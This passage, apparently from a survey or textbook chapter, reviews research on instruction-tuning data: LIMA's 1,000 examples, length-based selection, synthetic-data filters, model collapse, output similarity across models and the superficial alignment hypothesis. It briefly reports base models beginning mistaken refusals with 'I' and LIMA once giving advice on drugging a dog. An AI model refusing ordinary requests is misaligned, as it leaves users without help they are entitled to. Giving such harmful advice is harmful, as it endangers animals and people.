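Here $a$ is the average distance from each new example to the nearest reference example. $b$ is the smallest average distance the software can get by pairing each new example with a different reference example. $\kappa$ is the average distance between two randomly chosen reference examples. Suppose the reference examples are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line and all three new ones are at 0. Every new example matches a reference example exactly, so $a$ is 0 and fidelity is 1. But pairing them with all three positions gives distances of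 0, 1 and 2, so $b$ is 1. With $\kappa$ at 0.89, diversity is 0.32.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument for small datasets in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
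| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, LIMA took the top answer to a highly rated question if that answer scored at least 10. It dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, and any written in the first person. The examples its researchers wrote themselves have a uniform tone and often acknowledge the question before answering it.

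Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 new requests. They usually preferred LIMA to a LLaMA of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The table gives the share of requests on which they preferred LIMA or had no clear preference.

| Compared with | LIMA preferred or equal |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude (2023) | 46% |
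| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures include ties, so they slightly overstate how often people preferred LIMA. People preferred GPT-4 on 57% of the requests. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples and LIMA on 1,000, but LIMA's training responses are about ten times as long, so Alpaca had only about five times as much response text.

LIMA did poorly on tasks that its training data covered thinly or not at all. The data contained no conversations, and 15 of the model's 42 replies in live chats failed. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, one of 46 failed. The 13 examples of declining harmful requests were too few to make the model safe. It handled only six of ten malicious requests safely, and gave one user advice on drugging a neighbor's dog.

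To find out which properties of the data mattered, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6:

- **Diversity.** Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples gave better results than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions.
- **Quality.** Filtered Stack Exchange data gave a score half a point higher than unfiltered data.
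- **Quantity.** Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold did not improve the score.

The first two results are hard to interpret. Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in much more than diversity, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The "quality" filter also removes short answers and imposes a style, so the half-point gain may have little to do with correctness. The third result covers only adding more data from one source, with the model's responses graded for helpfulness. Self-Instruct's gains had also nearly leveled off by 16,000 instructions, again on open-ended requests.

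### What "quality" had been measuring

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used a much cruder selection method, taking the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared this set with LIMA, all of Alpaca, and the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo had graded highest. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
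|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| 1,000 graded highest | 2.69 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 6.76 | 5.64 |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16 | 7.13 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6.00 | 11.74 | 8.44 |

Training on the longest responses beat training on the whole dataset for all three base models, but it did not always beat the other selections. LIMA was ahead on Llama-2-13B, and on Llama-2-7B the longest responses led LIMA by about three requests out of 805. Their advantage on Llama-2-7B was larger in direct comparisons, where GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest responses in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA model in 28.3%.

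The two models wrote answers of similar length, even though LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long, so GPT-4 was probably not just rewarding longer answers. When Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues prompted Mistral models trained on different data to write answers of similar length, the judges still preferred the one trained on the longest responses. People told to ignore length preferred it to the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 judgments. This is fairly good evidence that the gain over Alpaca is real, though the human test did not include LIMA.

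GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of the longest examples only 3.5 out of 5, well below its highest scores. Such a grader estimates how well a response answers its request, so a correct one-line answer can get full marks, but such an answer teaches a model little about how to organize an explanation or stay on the subject. On open-ended tests, "quality" seems to have meant mostly that a response was detailed and well organized. In support of this, rewriting the examples nearly doubled Llama-2-7B's win rate, while the model's answers became slightly shorter.

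None of these selection methods checked whether the responses were correct. On a set of factual and reasoning tests, the LIMA model averaged 55.9% and the untuned Llama-2-7B 53.1%, while the model trained on the longest responses scored about one point higher than the untuned model. Choosing by length is a good, simple baseline for training an assistant that writes well, but it does not filter out false responses.

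### Varying diversity at a fixed size

To isolate the effect of diversity, an experiment has to keep the number of examples the same. Wang, Manole and colleagues did this with GSM8K, which has about 7,400 training problems in grade-school mathematics. They used between 0.1% and 10% of the problems as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write enough variants of each to make every dataset about the same size.

| Share of problems used as seeds | Seeds, approximately | Variants of each seed |
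|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 999 |
| 1% | 74 | 99 |
| 10% | 740 | 9 |

GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions for all the datasets, and GPT-5.4 changed the numbers in any problem whose answer was not a positive whole number. Correctness should therefore be about the same across the datasets. The team then fine-tuned the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on each dataset.

Accuracy on new GSM8K problems rose clearly with the number of seeds at both model sizes, though the larger model did well even with few seeds. For the smaller model, the diversity score correlated with accuracy at 0.973. Fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. Models evidently learn much less from a thousand variants of the same problem than from a thousand examples built from many problems.

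The correlation is a weaker test of the diversity score itself. It is based on seven datasets, and both diversity and accuracy rise with the number of seeds, so counting the seeds might have predicted accuracy almost as well. The team also used the first problems in the file as seeds, so the smallest set depends heavily on which seven problems came first.

Another dataset contained one variant of every GSM8K problem and none of the originals. Training on it gave higher accuracy than training on the original problems with their human-written solutions. Wang, Manole and colleagues take this as a sign that diversity explains the gains better than including the original problems does. GPT-5.2's solutions may also have been easier to learn from than the human-written ones.

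Seeds can also be chosen to fill gaps. Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, placed existing mathematics examples on a map of the student model's embeddings and looked for regions with few examples, where the student tended to do worse. They took two seeds from opposite sides of such a region, averaged their embeddings, and had the student turn the average back into text. A teacher, Mistral-Large, then wrote a new problem from the seeds and this text. For comparison, they had the same teacher work from random seeds. These are the GSM8K scores, in percent:

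| Model | Before | 500 examples: random / sparse | 1,000 examples: random / sparse | 4,500 examples: random / sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3 8B Code | 55.0 | 76.1 / 78.2 | 76.1 / 79.0 | 77.3 / 79.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 74.0 | 78.6 / 82.4 | 78.6 / 80.6 | 78.5 / 81.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4 | 35.4 / 62.0 | 55.8 / 72.5 | 72.3 / 74.6 |

Seeds from sparse regions did better every time. But the student is weak in those regions, so the new problems may be harder for it as well as more varied. The two methods also use different prompts.

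A developer with a huge pool of prompts can improve diversity by selecting from it, without writing more. *ALMA* (2024) describes generating 100 million prompts with a method based on Self-Instruct and sorting them into a million clusters by the base model's internal representations. Each training round takes one unused prompt from each of, say, 50,000 clusters, because random sampling would mostly pick common kinds of prompt.

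### When more data still helps

The last table also shows that the need for data depends on the model. With random seeds, going from 500 to 4,500 examples raised Mistral 7B's score by 37 points but barely changed the scores of the Granite models, which were already strong at these problems. A model may need only a few examples to bring out an ability it already has, but many more to learn a new one.

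Most of the recent evidence on reasoning still favors small sets. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples are often enough, and that adding more sometimes makes results worse. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), doubling a reasoning dataset of mixed quality hardly changed the average score and lowered mathematics accuracy by 4.92%. Enlarging the set by only 0.4% with high-quality data improved the average.

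Small datasets often get many more passes, however, so the number of examples is a poor guide to the amount of training. Zhou and colleagues ran up to 15 passes over LIMA's data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared two training runs of equal length on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One made 128 passes over 400 long reasoning examples, and the other made a single pass over 51,200 different ones. The run with 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on AIME and GPQA, with no additional forgetting. More passes stopped helping once the model had fully memorized the examples.

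The other 50,800 examples may still be useful despite this result. With a fixed training budget, more examples mean fewer passes over each, and one pass may be too few to learn a long chain of reasoning. A developer with a larger budget could make several passes over the bigger set.

A dataset can grow by adding new prompts or by adding more responses to the same prompts. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes seven reasoning datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, separates the two. New prompts cover more topics and kinds of problem, while extra responses show the model other ways to solve the same problem. LIMA's quantity test added prompts from a single source, so it could not show the effect of a wider range of tasks. With Super-NaturalInstructions, adding new tasks kept helping long after adding more examples of the same task had stopped.

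The claim that a small dataset is enough therefore holds best when the base model already has the ability, the examples are varied and detailed, training makes enough passes over them, and the test rewards the form of an answer. It is a poor guide for a weak base model or for a product that must handle many kinds of request, such as conversations and attempts at misuse. Jais 3 still used 22.2 million examples.

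### What filters let through

Because large synthetic datasets contain many errors, developers filter them. Each common method has a characteristic blind spot.

| Filter | What it keeps | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Responses with an acceptable length, format or vote count | A fluent answer with a false fact |
| Agreement | The answer that most of the model's samples share | A mistake the model makes consistently |
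| Model judge | Responses that a model grades highly | A mistake the judge would also make |
| Running code | Programs that pass a set of tests | A bug that no test triggers |

Rules are easy to apply and catch obvious failures such as empty or repeated responses. They work best when people have already checked the responses, as with the Stack Exchange votes that LIMA used, but a popular answer can still be wrong.

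DS2-Instruct keeps an answer only if at least three of five samples share it. An answer that the model gives 60% of the time passes with a probability of 68%, whether it is right or wrong. Filtering by agreement also tends to remove the hardest questions, from which the student might have learned most, and it cannot be used for stories or advice, where good answers can differ.

Language models can grade open-ended responses, but they are less reliable when several answers are equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Scores from language models, including dedicated reward models, matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about a response or when the responses were similar in quality. A filter that keeps only the highest-scoring response may therefore discard others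 that people like just as much, reducing diversity without improving quality.

Running code gives the firmest evidence, since a program either passes a test or fails it, but tests can miss errors. For example, a function might look for the largest number in a list by starting from zero and replacing it whenever it finds a larger number. It passes every test with positive numbers but returns 0 instead of −2 for a list of −5 and −2. Tests also don't check whether a program is readable or secure unless someone writes them to do so.

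When developers filter mathematics solutions, they often check only the final answer, which can be correct even if the method is wrong. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method fails for almost all other fractions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that checking the final answer is not enough, and that results improve when the filter also considers whether each step is relevant and follows from the previous one.

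### Training on model output over generations

Filters matter more if models repeatedly train on text from earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the danger of this, called model collapse, widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes their finding that when model output is used indiscriminately, rare events in the original data disappear and the model's behavior narrows.

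Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose one text in a thousand is about beekeeping, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 texts. The chance that none is about beekeeping is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none is, and the next model trains only on those texts, that model and its successors have no examples of the subject to learn from. Common subjects are very unlikely to disappear this way. Real models also make errors, which later models can copy and add to.

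In this example, each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if developers keep the original data and add the synthetic data to it. The beekeeping texts then remain available to every later model, although the original data makes up a shrinking share of the total. If every generation adds as much text as the original set contained, that share is a tenth after nine generations. Regularly adding new human text is another remedy, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

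Synthetic text can still be worse than human text for training, even when it does not cause a runaway decline. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating data still leaves a poorer final model than training purely on real data. *Context Collapse* describes a theoretical result that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This result concerns the limits of further improvement, so it is consistent with the finding that keeping the original data prevents collapse.

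These results apply only partly to instruction tuning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the same loop can arise when developers repeatedly fine-tune a model on generated data, but Self-Instruct runs for only one generation. Developers also filter the data, and a filter that uses outside information, such as a test of a program, can correct some of a model's errors. A filter that favors typical answers could instead speed up the loss of rare ones. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites earlier work in which variety of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning fell over generations of training on synthetic text.

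### How similar different models' answers are

Using several models to write the data may add little variety, because different models can give much the same answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

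Jiang and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest shared training data or contamination with synthetic text, among other possibilities. If synthetic data is responsible, sharing it between developers makes their models more alike.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a typical similarity of about 0.11, but any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. For pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests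 suggests.

They also reexamined the best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. When they tried 12 subjects with 15 newer models, the metaphors for time were again among the least varied. People have long compared time to a river, and neither study has usable human answers to show whether people's metaphors would vary more.

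Tripto and colleagues do have human text for comparison, though for a different task. They collected over a million YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common, and had 35 models write comments on the same videos. Comments from different models were less alike than repeated comments from one model, and combining models brought the diversity closer to that of human comments. Assigning each model a different aspect of the video, such as its humor or technical details, brought it closer still. People's comments were still more diverse than any of the combinations.

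Changing the prompt is easier than adding models. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to answer as a startling poet, the embeddings of their answers became more varied. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Such prompts may therefore add more new phrasing than new content to training data.

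## What instruction tuning changes in the model

Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA on only 1,000 examples and explained its success with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, tuning makes the model respond to a request as a helpful assistant would, instead of continuing it as if it were part of a forum thread or an exam paper. The hypothesis would explain why GPT-3 improved by training on its own answers, even though many were wrong. It would also mean that neither FLAN's converted datasets nor any generated ones could teach a model much that is new.

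### Which words change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) compares Llama-2-7B with its chat version one token at a time. The chat model answers a request, always choosing its most probable token. For each token in the answer, the study then gives the base model the same request and the preceding tokens, and measures how highly the base model ranks the chat model's choice.

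Across 1,000 requests, the base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic or cautionary, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot". If the chat model answers "Thank you for asking! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", the base model would be unlikely to begin with "Thank", but it would probably also rank "1989" first after "The Berlin Wall fell in". The two models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

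The chat version of Llama 2 had also gone through reinforcement learning, so these figures do not measure instruction tuning alone. But Lin and colleagues found similar results in two model pairs where the tuned model had gone through only SFT. In those pairs, about 5% to 7% of tokens were outside the base model's top three predictions.

This method makes the models look more alike than they are, because the base model only has to continue an answer that the chat model has already begun. Small differences at each token also add up. If the two models had a 77.7% chance of agreeing on their first-choice token at each position, independent of the other positions, they would agree on ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time.

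### A prompt in place of training

If tuning mainly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might work as well as tuning. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt with general directions for an assistant and three example requests with answers. The answers imitate a chatbot by restating the question, using a numbered list where it fits, and ending with a friendly summary. One declines to help torture a friend who stole money and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

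OpenAI's models graded the responses to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Plain prompt, no examples | Prompt with three styled examples | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

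Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 when the example answers were written in a plain style. The style of the examples matters, but this result also suggests that the graders reward style heavily, which favors any method that imitates the style they prefer. Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents.

### Training on responses without requests

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned base models on LIMA's responses after deleting all the instructions. Each training example kept the usual chat markers but left the request empty, so nothing connected the response to a question.

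On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the response-only version of Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 43.3% against the same base model trained on LIMA in the normal way, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The untuned model's win rate against the same opponent was 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

One explanation is that a base model already associates requests with suitable answers but rarely answers them. Suppose it follows a request for a pancake recipe with another request 90% of the time, a recipe 2% of the time and a letter of complaint 0.01% of the time. If training makes every kind of answer, including the letter, a hundred times as likely relative to other text, the model will write a recipe about two-thirds of the time and a letter of complaint less than 1% of the time.

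To check this, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model gave the response to an Alpaca request a higher probability than the response to a different one. The untuned Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. Some LIMA responses begin by restating the question, which could have substituted for the missing instruction, so they also removed those openings, and OLMo's win rate barely changed.

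An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, got similar results with four newer base models and the responses from Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA. Averaged over the three datasets, people judged 84% of responses acceptable for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 90% for the 9-billion-parameter one. When the training responses included refusals of harmful requests, the models also learned to refuse such requests, about as often as normally tuned models do.

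Leaving the instructions out of training mattered more when a request had several exact requirements. On InFoBench, which scores a response by how many of the prompt's separate requirements it meets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.77 after normal tuning on Alpaca and 0.69 after training on the responses alone. When asked to put keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons, after each exam question, the response-only model put them before the question and used commas. FLAN's performance fell much more when Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from its training, but they used an older base model and mainly tasks with short, fixed answers.

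### Poems, recipes and chess games

Response-only training still shows the model a wide range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next trained on one narrow kind of text at a time, with the requests included. In the poetry data, for instance, each request was "Write a poem called" followed by a title, and the response was the poem. The table gives each narrowly trained model's win rate against the normally tuned model on general requests.

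| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Grade-school math | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems could explain in ordinary prose how the American states got their names. Training still left traces in some answers. A model trained on recipes began its answer with a hyphen, as if listing ingredients, and one trained on mathematics tended to end its answers with the marker that introduces a final number in its training data. On requests that closely resembled school mathematics, the mathematics model kept to the format it had learned.

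Chess was the exception, as the model answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games have few common openings. A model that puts nearly all its probability on those openings is unlikely to start any other kind of answer.

These models are much weaker assistants than the response-only models, so a varied set of responses is useful. But a team that fine-tunes a base model for one job may unintentionally produce a general assistant, and Hewitt and colleagues advise testing the model's safety as if it were one.

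### Three rules written by hand

The Llama comparison found that most tokens stay the same, but it may still be hard to work out which ones should change. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, while the other 5% take great skill to find. To see how simple the necessary changes could be, they left Llama-2-7B untrained and adjusted its probabilities with fixed rules:

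$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w, x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $w$ is a possible next token, and $r$ is the sum of the rules' scores for $w$. A score of zero leaves the token's weight unchanged.

| Rule | Score | Effect on the token's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Make ending more likely as the response grows | 15 × length / 250 for the end token | About 400 times as large after 100 tokens |
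| Adjust 15 fixed tokens | For example, −5 for "I" and +1 for an exclamation mark | 0.007 times and 2.7 times as large |
| Discourage repetition | −1.5 for any token already used | 0.22 times as large |

The rules penalize "I" because base models often used it to begin mistaken refusals. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.5, "The" 0.3 and "Here" 0.2. After the penalty, "I" falls to less than 1%, "The" rises to about 60% and "Here" to about 40%, so the response begins with "The".

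With all three rules, the win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, about the same as the rate after training on poems or mathematics. Removing the rule about endings lowered it to 10.4%, removing the one about repetition to 14.3%, and removing the 15 fixed changes to 16.3%. The rules contain no information about the subject of a request, so any useful content in the answers comes from the base model. Many answers were still poor. For example, when asked how the states got their names, the adjusted model gave a general description of the United States.

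### Base models that have already seen instructions

Developers now often include instruction data in pretraining, which complicates all of these experiments because the base model is already partly instruction-tuned. If the model follows requests after tuning on 1,000 examples, or on poems, the instruction data in pretraining may be the cause. Tuning also appears to improve scores less than it used to, because the untuned model starts from a higher score.

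Hewitt and colleagues used two base models partly because pretraining data may already contain instruction data. They had no assurance that Llama 2's did not, but the developers of the February 2024 version of OLMo they used had not intentionally included any. The two models gave similar results, which suggests that the results do not depend on deliberately including instruction data in pretraining.

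Accidental instruction data is almost impossible to exclude from pretraining because ordinary web text contains many questions with answers. An and colleagues suggest that models may learn how questions and answers go together from sites such as Stack Exchange. The claim that pretraining teaches a model to answer requests is therefore plausible, but pretraining is a stage of development, and the text used in it can vary. If that text included millions of demonstrations, the model learned from demonstrations even if its developers call it a base model.

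### Tasks that keep improving with more data

Most of the tests so far reward a response for reading like a good answer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested mathematics, programming, instructions with checkable requirements, and questions that require two facts in succession. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, up to about 10,000, and found that scores roughly followed a power law:

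$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

$P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.6. Such a curve gets flatter but has no point at which the model has learned enough. (It can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%.)

They also compared LIMA with task-specific data, using 1,000 examples of each to train Llama-3-8B:

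| | Trained on LIMA | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math, correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Two-step questions, correct | 21% | 36% |
| Grade-school math, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA model's responses, even though the model was wrong about 85% of the time. This is a serious problem for the earlier evidence, much of which comes from model judges comparing the general quality of responses.

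The result does not prove that the 1,000 mathematics examples taught the model new mathematics. An and colleagues found that untuned Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative, scored 55.7% on the same benchmark with eight worked solutions in the prompt. LIMA may have failed to bring out an ability the model already had.

Raghavendra and colleagues examined the mistakes to separate style from reasoning. Format errors had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept declining. Their statistical case is weaker than this pattern suggests, because in mathematics, total mistakes across the stages of training correlated almost as strongly with format errors (r² = 0.93) as with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98).

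Fine-tuning can also add facts. The team collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining and wrote two questions about each. One was about the fact itself, such as which artist had the most-streamed song on Spotify in 2023, and the other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. After fine-tuning on the events and the direct questions, the base model answered 37% of the two-step questions correctly. A model that had first trained on other two-step questions, none of them about recent events, got 55%. The earlier training evidently made the fine-tuning on news events more useful, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

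### How many bytes it takes to adapt a model

Part of this disagreement is about words, because the hypothesis had no precise, agreed definition. Raghavendra and colleagues took it to mean that a few examples should be enough for a model to reach its best score. In 2025, Chen and colleagues instead counted knowledge as superficial if retraining the output layer alone was enough to bring it out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it:

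$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, and $P$ is a program. In the second line, the program can also use a model's parameters, $\theta$, which do not count toward its length. For example, a program that reaches 90% on grade-school mathematics without a language model would have to interpret English sentences, plan solutions and calculate answers, so it would be very long. With a good model, it might need only a few lines to load and prompt it. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pretrained model makes the shortest program very short for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

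No procedure can always find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs and measured their lengths. Each program contains either a prompt, training examples for fine-tuning the model, or a small set of extra parameters to attach to it. The programs compress the text using the model's predictions. A token with a probability of one-half takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten, so a program needs few bits to store text to which the model already assigns high probability.

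| Model and task | Without adaptation | With a short program | Length of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, grade-school math | below 30% | 72.2% | 545 bytes |
| Olmo 3 32B, grade-school math | below 30% | 78.4% | about 151 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, English-to-French translation | 22.6 BLEU | 34.4 BLEU | 499 bytes |

A 151-kilobyte program is the size of a small photograph, whereas the pretraining text for Olmo 3 7B is about 23.7 terabytes. The researchers used models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, which should reduce the problem of instruction data in later stages but may not eliminate it.

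They also compared checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its development. With randomly set parameters, Olmo 3 7B never got above 1.1% in mathematics, however long the program. The pretrained checkpoint reached 67.6%, but only with a program of about 625 kilobytes. The finished model gained little from programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes. Pretraining makes a good score possible, and post-training, which here includes reinforcement learning as well as SFT, makes it possible with a much shorter program. Post-training also raises the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters.

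Some of the reduction in program length may come from practice on the test tasks, because both models' post-training data included examples like those in the benchmarks. The lengths are also upper limits, and some are probably far too high. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best mathematics score, which is the size of a complete fine-tuned copy. The compressed training data takes up less than four megabytes, so a far shorter program could in principle reach the same score by redoing the training.

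This definition removes much of the conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues. A higher target score can require a longer program, so continued improvement with more data is consistent with the hypothesis. The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. It counts the size of any extra parameters but not the 395,000 mathematics problems used to train them, so a change that is small in bytes can still take a lot of data to find.

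The remaining difference is one of degree. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. They also measure one task at a time, while a general assistant has to handle thousands.

### Changes inside the network

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared these numbers in base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B. They chose these models because both have versions tuned with supervised fine-tuning alone.

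In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a similarity score with a maximum of 1 stayed above 0.98 through most layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last. In models the team fine-tuned themselves, the parameters of the later layers also changed most. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the last layer changed about twice as much as the early ones.

This gives the hypothesis some support, since the last layers are closest to the choice of words, but part of the pattern would be expected anyway, because each layer works on the output of the one before and small differences can build up. The layers that change most are also not the best ones to train. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 37.5% on grade-school mathematics when Zhao and colleagues trained only a fifth of its layers, located just off the middle, compared with 28% for training small additions to every layer. In other sizes of the model,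 training only the first or last fifth of the layers did worse than training them all. Changing only the output is apparently not enough for mathematics.

Another experiment swapped blocks of layers between base and tuned models to find out which layers matter. The swaps changed the MMLU score by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little to support a conclusion about where the model stores what it learned.

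### When answers improve and the ability does not

Testing a base model with questions can underestimate its abilities, because the model may not be good at answering questions. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, avoided this by testing the same ability in two ways. Their short stories describe someone moving objects around a room. For example, Nora might put a key in a basket and then move it to a box.

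| Test | What the model gets | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A question about where the key is | The model writes "box" |
| Implicit | Two continuations, in which Nora later takes the key from the box or from somewhere else | The model gives the first a higher probability |

Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's accuracy on the explicit test by as much as 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve performance overall on the implicit test, and the score of the 1-billion-parameter version fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base models could already track the stories, but many could not report the result when asked.

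This is probably the clearest evidence for the hypothesis, because it measures the ability separately from the answer. But it covers only one fairly simple ability, which the base models had nearly mastered, so tuning had little room to improve it, unlike a harder ability such as multi-step mathematics.

### Facts the model does not know

If a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, demonstrations containing facts it didn't learn there may do harm. Suppose a training response gives Graz as the birthplace of an obscure painter. If the base model learned this in pretraining and gives "Graz" a probability of 0.8, the token adds 0.22 to the loss. If it didn't learn this and gives "Graz" a probability of 0.001, the token adds 6.9, about 31 times as much. Training then strongly raises the probability of naming a town. One example seldom teaches the model the fact reliably, but many such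 examples can teach it to name some town whenever a user asks where a painter was born.

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found this effect in models trained to answer factual questions without a source to consult. Fine-tuning on facts that the base model did not know made it hallucinate more, meaning that it stated more falsehoods as if they were true. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended the test to general instruction data. They took 3,468 first exchanges from Open Assistant and rewrote the responses to fit what a particular base model knew:

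1. GPT-5 mini divides each response into separate claims and writes five questions about every factual one.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
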